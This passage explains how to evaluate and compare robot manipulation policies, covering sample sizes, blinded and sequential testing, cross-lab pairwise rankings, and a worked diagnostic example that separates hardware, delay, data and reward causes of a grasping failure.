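With few rollouts, two equally good policies can appear to differ. If both succeed 70% of the time and each gets ten rollouts, their success counts will differ by three or more about 22% of the time. A real difference can also be hidden. If one policy succeeds 70% of the time and the other 80%, the worse one will match or beat the better one in about 40% of ten-rollout comparisons.

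To tell success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For 70% and 80%, $n$ is about 290. For 60% and 80%, it is about 80.

### Running a fair comparison

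More rollouts don't help if the conditions favour one policy. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to avoid this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, where they tested whether a robot learns a task better after training on many others. They trained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations, then trained copies of it further on single tasks. They compared these fine-tuned policies with single-task policies, which had the same design but learned one task from scratch. On simpler tasks, they also tested the pretrained policy without fine-tuning.

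The real-robot tests ran in small batches. In each batch, every policy had one rollout from the same starting arrangement, in random order. Between rollouts, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image lined up with a stored one. Random order prevents a change in the light or the hardware from affecting only one policy.

The operators didn't know which policy was running. This mattered because they ended a rollout when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously or seemed stuck. An operator who hoped the new policy would win might have waited longer before deciding it was stuck.

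How long the robot gets can change the result a great deal. Barreiros and colleagues recalculated some of the real success rates using the simulator's fixed time limits:

| Task | Policy | Success, operator's judgement | Success, simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | Single-task | 44% | 20% |
| | Pretrained only | 20% | 4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 82% | 70% |
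| Turn a mug the right way up | Single-task | 84% | 46% |
| | Pretrained only | 56% | 28% |
| | Fine-tuned | 88% | 50% |

The policies kept the same order, but their success rates fell by 12 to 38 points. A researcher who chose the time limit after seeing the results could therefore widen or narrow a gap between policies, even without meaning to. Cowling fixed his rule in advance and counted a ball still in the gripper after 30 seconds as a failure.

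Success labels also need checking. At Toyota, people who had not run the tests rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the original label in 2.3% of those they checked, close to the rate in Cowling's check. Errors of this size hardly affect a 30-point gap, but they could hide the difference between 97% and 99%.

### Which differences survived

Barreiros and colleagues ran 1,800 real rollouts, 50 for each combination of policy, task and condition, and more than 47,000 simulated ones, usually 200 per combination. For each task, a statistical test limited the chance of finding a false difference to 5%. When there were three policies, they divided the 5% among the three pairwise comparisons (a Bonferroni correction).

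The table shows the number of comparisons between fine-tuned and single-task policies in which the test found a difference in success rate. "Changed" conditions included new objects or a different station for the real robots, and new lighting, textures and camera positions in simulation.

| Tasks and conditions | Comparisons | Fine-tuned better | Single-task better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, tasks seen in pretraining, normal | 3 | 2 | 0 |
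| Real, tasks seen in pretraining, changed | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Real, new complex tasks, normal | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated, tasks seen in pretraining, normal | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulated, tasks seen in pretraining, changed | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Simulated, new complex tasks, normal | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulated, new complex tasks, changed | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Even with 50 rollouts per policy, 7 of the 13 real-robot comparisons were inconclusive. When the researchers pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better both in simulation and on the real robots. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy never clearly beat the single-task policy on a real robot, and it was clearly worse in 3 of 8 comparisons.

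The two simulated wins for single-task policies need some caution, because a 5% error rate per task could produce about one false difference among 16 tasks. The win at turning a cup upside down has a visible cause, since the fine-tuned policy never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 rollouts, much like Cowling's motionless arm. The researchers found no distinct kind of failure in the other task, stacking plates.

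These tests account for chance in the rollouts but not in training. Cowling's SmolVLA runs varied widely even on the same demonstrations, so a method can look good because of one lucky training run. Pooling tasks reduces this risk for Toyota's result because each task had its own fine-tuning run, but all the fine-tuned policies started from the same pretrained network.

On the project's web page, Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. They estimate that with 50 rollouts, the interval is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide.

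### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The number of rollouts is hard to choose because nobody knows how large the gap is before the test. Running 20, checking for significance, and running more if the result is unclear makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for one. Checking an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate to about 14%.

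A sequential test allows for these repeated checks. Toyota's study used an established one, and Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed another, STEP, for the small numbers of trials common in robotics. It works as follows:

1. Before testing, the lab chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the most rollouts it would be willing to run per policy.
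2. A program spreads the 5% evenly over those rollouts. With a maximum of 50, each one adds 0.1% to the allowance, and any unused part carries over.
3. For every possible number of rollouts, the program works out which pairs of success counts are strong enough evidence to stop. It chooses them so that two equally good policies would rarely produce them, whatever success rate they share.
4. After each new pair of rollouts, the lab looks up the two counts and either stops or continues.

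Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to two checkpoints from one training run on folding a towel. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 56% of 50 rollouts and the later one in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 rollouts per policy with a maximum of 50, or 23 with a maximum of 500, so the larger maximum added only four rollouts per policy. The later checkpoint's action error on validation data was only 16% lower, although its success rate was 36 percentage points higher.

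Policies with closer success rates were much harder to separate. Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 rollouts and OpenVLA in 76%, and neither STEP nor the two other sequential tests reached a decision. If those were the true rates, the lab would need to allow for about 500 rollouts per policy to tell them apart. An undecided test is therefore weak evidence that two policies are equally good.

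STEP only handles success or failure, so it can't use partial credit. It also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same range of situations throughout, so its guarantee no longer holds if a gripper pad wears out halfway through.

### Pairwise tests in many laboratories

A single laboratory can control its conditions closely, but it has a limited number of rooms and objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads evaluation across seven universities that have the same type of robot arm. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, then sets up any scene and writes any instruction they choose. They run both policies from closely matched starting conditions without knowing which is which. They then give each a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred, and explain why.

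Turning these preferences into a ranking is harder than counting wins, because an easy task rarely separates two policies. Atreya and colleagues' model therefore sorts comparisons into types of task. For type $t$, the chance of preferring policy A to policy B is

$$\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is a policy's general ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of the task type, and $\psi$ is the policy's particular strength or weakness on it. The two factors work like the chance that A does well and the chance that B doesn't. If A does well 70% of the time and B 40%, A wins outright in 42% of comparisons and B in 12%. On a much easier task, where the same gap in ability gives 98% and 94%, A wins outright in about 6% and B in about 2%. The odds still favour A by about 3.5 to 1, but most comparisons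 no longer separate the policies.

From 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies, RoboArena produced a ranking close to one based on all seven policies attempting every task, a total of 4,284 rollouts. Its ranking was closer than that of a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. However, the check favours RoboArena because the full ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators, and two of every seven rollouts in it were the ones RoboArena had used. The result is therefore better evidence that a sample of pairs can approximate the full set than that RoboArena predicts performance in new settings.

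Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that letting evaluators choose their own scenes makes it hard to change one condition at a time, and that they haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately gives false ratings.

RoboArena is open to other laboratories. A lab that runs one comparison earns a credit for one comparison of its own policy, and several institutions sponsor free trials for researchers without a robot. A larger project, RoboColosseum, was under way by November 2026. According to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026), it gives access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments, from SO-101 arms like Cowling's to humanoids. Its partners, including Hugging Face, plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing and publish every rollout, including the failures. That would make it harder for a lab to report only its best runs.

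At three minutes per rollout, including the reset, ten thousand hours allows 200,000 rollouts, or about 1,400 per environment. Telling a policy that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 580 rollouts across the two policies, so each environment could support only two such comparisons.

### What a success count leaves out

When policies are scored by success rate, one that completes 11 of 12 steps gets the same zero as one that never moves. Toyota's evaluators therefore also answered yes-or-no questions about each step. For setting a breakfast tray, there were 12 questions, such as whether the robot opened the cabinet and whether the milk cup was upright. Fine-tuning clearly helped on four of the five new real-world tasks by this measure, and on two by success rate.

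With partial credit, a robot that always misses the last step would average 92% on the tray task without ever finishing it. The second reviewers disagreed with 6.3% of the answers, so the answers were also less reliable than the success labels.

Recording where each rollout ended can be more useful than only counting successes. Cowling sorted his rollouts into four stages: starting, reaching the ball, carrying it and delivering it. With more demonstrations, ACT's failures moved from reaching the ball to grasping it and then disappeared, while π0.5's remaining failures were in grasping. A lab could use such a breakdown to decide which part of the task to demonstrate more often.

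Success counts also don't measure speed. RoboArena's evaluators regularly gave two policies equal progress scores but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. A success by the language model that took about 30 minutes per completed task on RoboDojo-RC counts the same as a success by a policy that finishes in one minute.

Some failures matter much more than others. Suppose policy A fails 10 times in 100 by leaving a glass where it was, and policy B fails 5 times in 100 by breaking it. B has the higher success rate, but if breaking the glass is 20 times as bad as failing to pick it up, B's failures are ten times as bad in total.

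Human help is also easy to miss, for instance when an operator frees a stuck object and the rollout still counts as a success. Somebody may also have to clear up after the task. If a robot attempts 60 jobs an hour and each failure takes two minutes to fix, it needs six minutes of help an hour at 95% success, but only 1.2 minutes at 99%. One attendant could then look after five times as many robots.

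### Rare failures take many trials

Measuring that difference between 95% and 99% takes many trials. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about $3/n$. A policy that succeeds 100 times in a row could still fail 3% of the time, or nearly twice an hour at 60 jobs an hour. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is 150 hours at three minutes each.

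When failures are rare, it also takes more rollouts to show that one policy fails half as often as another. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 rollouts per policy, while detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300.

This is becoming a practical problem as policies improve. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The leading policy now succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because getting a good signal takes so long once models do fairly well.

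Comparing policies takes fewer trials when the tasks are harder. Barreiros and colleagues aimed for success rates around 50% so that differences between policies would show, and they caution that the absolute rates depend on how hard they made the tasks. A buyer who needs to know how often a robot will fail at an easy job still has to count failures at that job. Robots already at work could provide enough attempts, since 100 robots each doing 60 jobs an hour make 6,000 attempts an hour. But someone has to label those attempts as successes or failures, and the starting positions are no longer matched across policies.

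## How to tell the causes apart

A success rate doesn't show why a policy fails. A loose joint, a misleading reward and a dim lamp can all produce the same success rate, and each needs a different fix. A lab can tell these causes apart by running a series of comparisons that each change one thing, starting with the easiest.

Suppose a lab has two versions of a policy for Cowling's ball task. Both learned from demonstrations and then had a short round of reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a visual reward model scored each attempt. The newer version trained longer on the demonstrations, and its loss (action error on held-out demonstrations) is 30% lower. On the real arm, each version succeeds in 8 of 20 rollouts. The counts in this example are invented.

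### Chance, hardware and timing

The fall in loss is almost certainly real, since the action error of ACT policies trained on the same data differed by only 4% to 7% in Cowling's study. The success rates are much less certain, because 8 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 22% to 61%. The lab therefore runs each version 100 times from matched starts, in random order, to check whether chance hid a large improvement. The older version succeeds 41 times and the newer one 40 times, which makes an improvement of more than about 13 percentage points unlikely.

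Most of the failed rollouts end with the ball slipping out of the gripper, so a worn gripper pad could be the cause. To test this, the lab puts the ball where it was in a recorded demonstration and sends the recorded commands to the arm again. The LeRobot library has a command for this, which Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots* recommends for checking how repeatable a robot's actions are. The policy isn't running, so only the hardware or the set-up can make the replay fail. The lab finds that 18 of 20 replays succeed, compared with 19 of 20 on the day of recording. The pad can still hold the ball, so it can't be the main cause of the failures.

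A failed replay would have been harder to interpret. *DexArena* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, replayed its successful demonstrations from the recorded starts and released only those that succeeded again. A simulated hand can't wear out, but a replay can still fail because the simulator can't restore the exact contact between hand and object. Small differences can then grow because a replay doesn't correct for them. *AnyPos* (2025) reports that on a real robot, a slightly misplaced fork was enough to make the gripper miss. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which replays real recordings in a simulator, allows up to eight attempts with the objects shifted by as much as 1 cm.

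The recorded movement may also be too fast for the robot. In *FeasibleCap* (2026), a real arm reproduced 10 of 20 demonstrations, and 16 of 20 when the system had warned the demonstrator about the arm's limits. The best comparison is therefore with earlier replays of the same demonstrations, made when the robot was known to work.

Replay uses neither the cameras nor the network, so it can't reveal a delay between observation and action. A policy that acts on old images may repeat a movement the arm has already made. In the simulated tests of *Homeward* (2026), unmodified policies scored 15 to 48 points lower when they acted on observations 0.25 seconds old. A slower network can cause this problem even if its loss is lower. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports smooth motion on a real robot with a total delay of about 40 ms, but jitter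 and much worse performance when the network alone took 60 ms.

To test for delay, the lab makes the arm pause until each new prediction is ready. Success should rise if old images were the problem, but it stays at 21 of 50. This test works because the ball lies still. In *VLALagBench* (2026), the robot also waited for each prediction, but a 100 ms delay still cut success at setting an object down from 71.5% to 40.5% when the target moved at 0.1 m/s. When targets were nearly still, a 200 ms delay lowered success by only a few percentage points. Training can also make a policy more tolerant of delay. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) trains the policy to account for actions still waiting to run. On three physical tasks with severe delay, it succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for an existing method.

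### Familiar starts and new ones

Next, the lab copies 100 starting scenes from the training demonstrations and sets up 100 new ones. If the demonstrations covered too few ball positions, the policy should do well from the copied starts and badly from the new ones. It succeeds 42 times from the copied starts and 39 from the new ones. Recording more ball positions is unlikely to fix the policy, because it fails most of the time even at positions it trained on.

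A large difference would have pointed to either too little variety in the demonstrations or too much training on them. Testing an earlier checkpoint would help separate the two. The lab also has to make sure that a copied start matches the original. Cowling located balls by fitting spheres of known size to the front-camera image, with a typical error of about 1 mm even when only 30% of a ball's width was in view.

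Two versions with the same average success rate can also succeed from different starts. The newer version might now succeed reliably from easy starts and almost never from hard ones, a pattern that Sun and colleagues found late in training. To check for this, the lab runs each version ten times from each of ten starts. With both versions, every start gives between two and seven successes, about the spread expected by chance if all the starts were equally hard.

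### The stage where rollouts fail

The lab then goes back to the 100 matched rollouts of each version and records how far each one got.

| Stage completed | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Start: the arm left its rest pose | 98 | 99 |
| Approach: the gripper reached the ball | 89 | 93 |
| Grasp: the arm lifted the ball | 46 | 45 |
| Place: the ball landed in the basket | 41 | 40 |

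In the newer version, only 45 (48%) of the 93 rollouts that reached the ball went on to lift it. If every stage except grasping were perfect, overall success would rise only to 48%. Raising the grasp rate to 95%, with the other stages unchanged, would raise overall success to about 79%.

When the lab computes action error by stage, it finds that error fell by 2% during the second around the grasp and by 32% everywhere else. The lower loss therefore comes mostly from copying the free movement more closely, which the older policy already did well enough.

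A failure may begin earlier than the stage where it becomes visible. For example, the arm might miss the grasp because it approached the ball badly. The lab checks for this by starting some rollouts in the middle of the task. With the gripper placed directly above the ball, the policy lifts it in 19 of 20 rollouts. With the gripper 10 mm to one side, it succeeds in 6 of 20. This suggests that the policy can grasp the ball but often can't correct a poor approach.

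### The demonstrator's answer

The lab saves the camera images from 60 moments just before the gripper closed in failed rollouts, and asks the demonstrator what they would do next. If the demonstrator and the policy agree, the lab should recheck the hardware and timing. If they disagree much more than they do on recorded demonstrations, the policy has probably reached situations it never learned to handle.

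The demonstrator would move sideways before closing the gripper in 41 of the 60 cases, but the policy does so in only 5. The policy's action error in these cases is four times its error on the grasp frames of held-out demonstrations, where the gripper was nearly always centred. DAgger would use the demonstrator's answers as new training data.

The demonstrator should see only what the policy sees. Hugging Face's tutorial suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a person should be able to do the task from the camera images alone. If the demonstrator can't tell from the images that the gripper is off centre, the likely cause is a badly placed camera. Some disagreements between the policy and the demonstrator are harmless, because more than one action may be good.

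### Replacing the reward and changing the scene

The visual reward model could still be at fault, for instance by giving high scores to near misses. To test this, the lab repeats the reinforcement learning with the same starting policy, optimiser and number of attempts, but takes the reward from the simulator's record of whether the ball is in the basket. Luo and colleagues used this kind of control in the drawer experiment. If the learned reward is bad, it should lead to fewer successes than the true reward, or to more of some particular failure. On the real arm, the policy trained on true completion succeeds in 43 of 100 rollouts and picks up a red ball in 4, compared with 40 and 5 for the policy trained on the learned reward. The learned reward therefore isn't holding success near 40%, although longer training with a good reward might still improve the grasp.

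Two rewards can also give different results because one moved the policy further from where it started. Luo and colleagues checked for this and found that Robometer's policies had moved about as far as policies trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-drawer failures. They also counted every rollout that opened the wrong drawer, including those that succeeded at the task, which a count of failures would have missed. Their share rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with true completion.

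Finally, the lab changes one feature of the scene at a time. It restores the light to its level during recording, then returns the light to normal and realigns the front camera, and then removes the red balls. If one of these features were the main cause, changing it should raise success sharply. The policy succeeds in 43, 42 and 41 of 100 trials, respectively, so none of them explains much. Even a sharp rise with more light might not have meant that the difference in lighting was the cause, because brighter light also lets a camera take sharper pictures of a moving arm.

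The remaining explanation is that the demonstrations rarely show how to recover from an off-centre approach. To test this, the lab records 40 short corrections that begin with the gripper to one side of the ball, adds them to the data and retrains the policy. To check whether any extra data would help as much, it also retrains a control policy with 40 extra ordinary demonstrations instead of the corrections. The policy with corrections succeeds in 67 of 100 rollouts and the control in 44.

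The same tests apply to other symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate changes when the lab repeats the test | Too few rollouts | Run more, in random order from matched starts |
| Replays that used to succeed now fail | Worn or badly calibrated hardware | Repair it and replay the same demonstrations |
| The arm jerks or repeats movements | Delay between image and action | Make the arm wait for each prediction |
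| The policy succeeds from training starts but fails from new ones | Too little variety, or too much training | Add varied demonstrations; separately, try an earlier checkpoint |
| The policy fails from training starts despite a low action error | Mistakes in situations the demonstrations lack | Compare extra corrections with extra ordinary demonstrations |
| The arm never leaves its rest pose | Idle frames in the demonstrations | Trim them and retrain |
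| Reward rises but success doesn't, or the robot handles the wrong object | A misspecified reward | Repeat the training with true completion as the reward |
| Success falls in another room or at another time of day | Light, camera position or another feature of the scene | Restore one feature at a time |

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

The lab in the example found out what kind of demonstration was missing. A lab may also need to find which existing demonstrations make the policy worse. Removing each one in turn and retraining would show this, but would take hundreds of training runs. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one trained policy and a set of its rollouts to estimate which demonstrations do harm.

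Their method first asks how the probability of an action $a'$ that the policy took in situation $s'$ would change if one demonstrated frame $(s,a)$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,M^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss on the frame, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The last two factors, with the minus sign, estimate how the weights would shift. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the action's log probability. To score a demonstration, the method sums $I$ over all pairs of one frame from the demonstration and one from a rollout, multiplies the sum by +1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, averages over rollouts, and divides by the demonstration's length.

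Suppose that, after this division, a demonstration's total is 0.6 for a failed rollout and 0.2 for a successful one. Its score is (−0.6 + 0.2)/2 = −0.2, which makes it a candidate for removal.

Agia and colleagues tested the scores by retraining on the selected demonstrations. In one real-world task, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle, either by sliding it or by first lifting it into position. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding, which was unreliable in the tests because the bin's weight was distributed differently. The original policy always failed. Selection favoured the lifting demonstrations, and retraining raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

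In another task, the robot had to choose how to pull a book off a shelf. The right choice depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations it also correlated with the colour of the background. Selection raised success from 44% to 84%. An alternative method, which compared states in successful and failed rollouts, seemed to attribute failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

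Each of these real-robot rates comes from 25 rollouts, so 84% has a 95% interval of 65% to 94%. The improvements are too large for that uncertainty to explain, but they show only that the selected demonstrations were better as a group. Agia and colleagues don't report how often the score wrongly identifies an individual demonstration as harmful. The method also adds up the demonstrations' separate effects, so it can misjudge demonstrations whose effects depend on each other. For example, if two demonstrations teach the same bad habit, removing only one may change little.

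*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation about 313 times faster, cutting it from roughly 8,055 GPU-hours to 26 for a large policy trained on 50 simulated tasks. Training on half of the demonstrations, chosen by their scores, then gave an average success rate of 30.3%, compared with 29.4% for the full set. On six real tasks, two-thirds of the demonstrations chosen by score gave 68%, compared with 60% for the full set and 50% for a random two-thirds. With 150 trials per policy, the 8-point gain over the full set could be due to chance. The 18-point gain over the random subset is stronger evidence that the scores identify useful demonstrations.

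### Automatic detection and description

Sorting hundreds of rollouts by hand is slow, so labs increasingly use a vision-language model to do it from recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 such models could tell success from failure in 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. Newer models may do better. All five purpose-built detectors, despite their specialised training, scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

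The models judged success well when they could tell from an object's movement, and badly when success depended on contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success. Cropping the images to the relevant part raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. In the ball task, such a model might count balls in the basket reliably but be much less useful for detecting a gripper that is 10 mm off centre.

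*FailBench* doesn't test whether a model can name the kind of failure. Earlier specialised models chose from a fixed list, while *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) treats the explanation as free text. Answers from a fixed list are easier to score, but the list may not include the true cause.

Other detectors monitor the policy while it runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a network's internal activity into features and names those that reliably accompany a fact, such as "object grasped" or "gripper about to close". The detector raises an alarm when the pattern of features differs from that of successful runs, and a language model then describes the features that contributed most. In the ball task, this might show whether the policy wrongly represented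 the gripper as over the ball or closed the gripper without representing it there.

Some feature names were checked by forcing the feature to stay active. In the policy OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 motion features. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the expected axis but in the opposite direction, so a feature's name doesn't always predict what activating it will do.

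Detecting failures worked much better than explaining them. In simulation, the alarm for π0.5 caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.991, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a real robot, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.84, depending on the task and the version of the detector. On a task with a pot and a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm.

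The written notes were right about the kind of failure in 15 of 48 simulated OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 real failures on the stove task. Yet 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA's grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record of internal features. So a description can accurately reflect what the network represented and still be wrong about the kind of failure.

False alarms matter more as robots fail less often. If a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, a detector with the error rates from simulation would raise about 78 alarms, of which 63% would be real. With the rates from the stove task, where a single false alarm made the false-alarm rate 13%, it would raise about 160, and fewer than a quarter would be real. Navasardyan and colleagues add that detectors based on a policy's internal activity become less accurate with clutter, new lighting, new objects and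 reworded instructions, conditions in which policies also often fail.

### When causes can't be separated

Changing one thing at a time can wrongly rule out two real causes. Suppose another arm has a slippery gripper pad and a policy that closes the gripper too early, and either fault is enough to lose the ball. In an invented test, success is 40% with both faults, 41% with a new pad, 43% with a retrained policy and 75% with both repairs. A lab that tried each repair separately, and undid it when success barely improved, would wrongly reject both. Real causes can overlap too. Trimming and brighter light each helped Cowling's motionless arm to start, so neither result accounts for the whole failure.

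Repairing one fault can also expose another. In the ball example, the corrections raised the number of balls lifted from 45 to 83. At the placing stage's earlier success rate, 74 of those balls would have reached the basket, but only 67 did. The policy was now lifting balls near the edge of the gripper, and more of them fell on the way. The lab therefore has to count failures by stage again after every repair.

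The reward comparison is the hardest to make outside a simulator. Luo and colleagues trained only in simulation, and repeating one of their training runs on a real arm would take 42 hours at 30 seconds per attempt, not counting resets. A position sensor can detect success on a drawer task, but for many tasks a person would have to label every attempt. Labelling with a vision-language model instead would bring back the kind of error the comparison is meant to detect. Without a simulator, the check Luo and colleagues run before training is more practical because it needs only a few hundred labelled rollouts.
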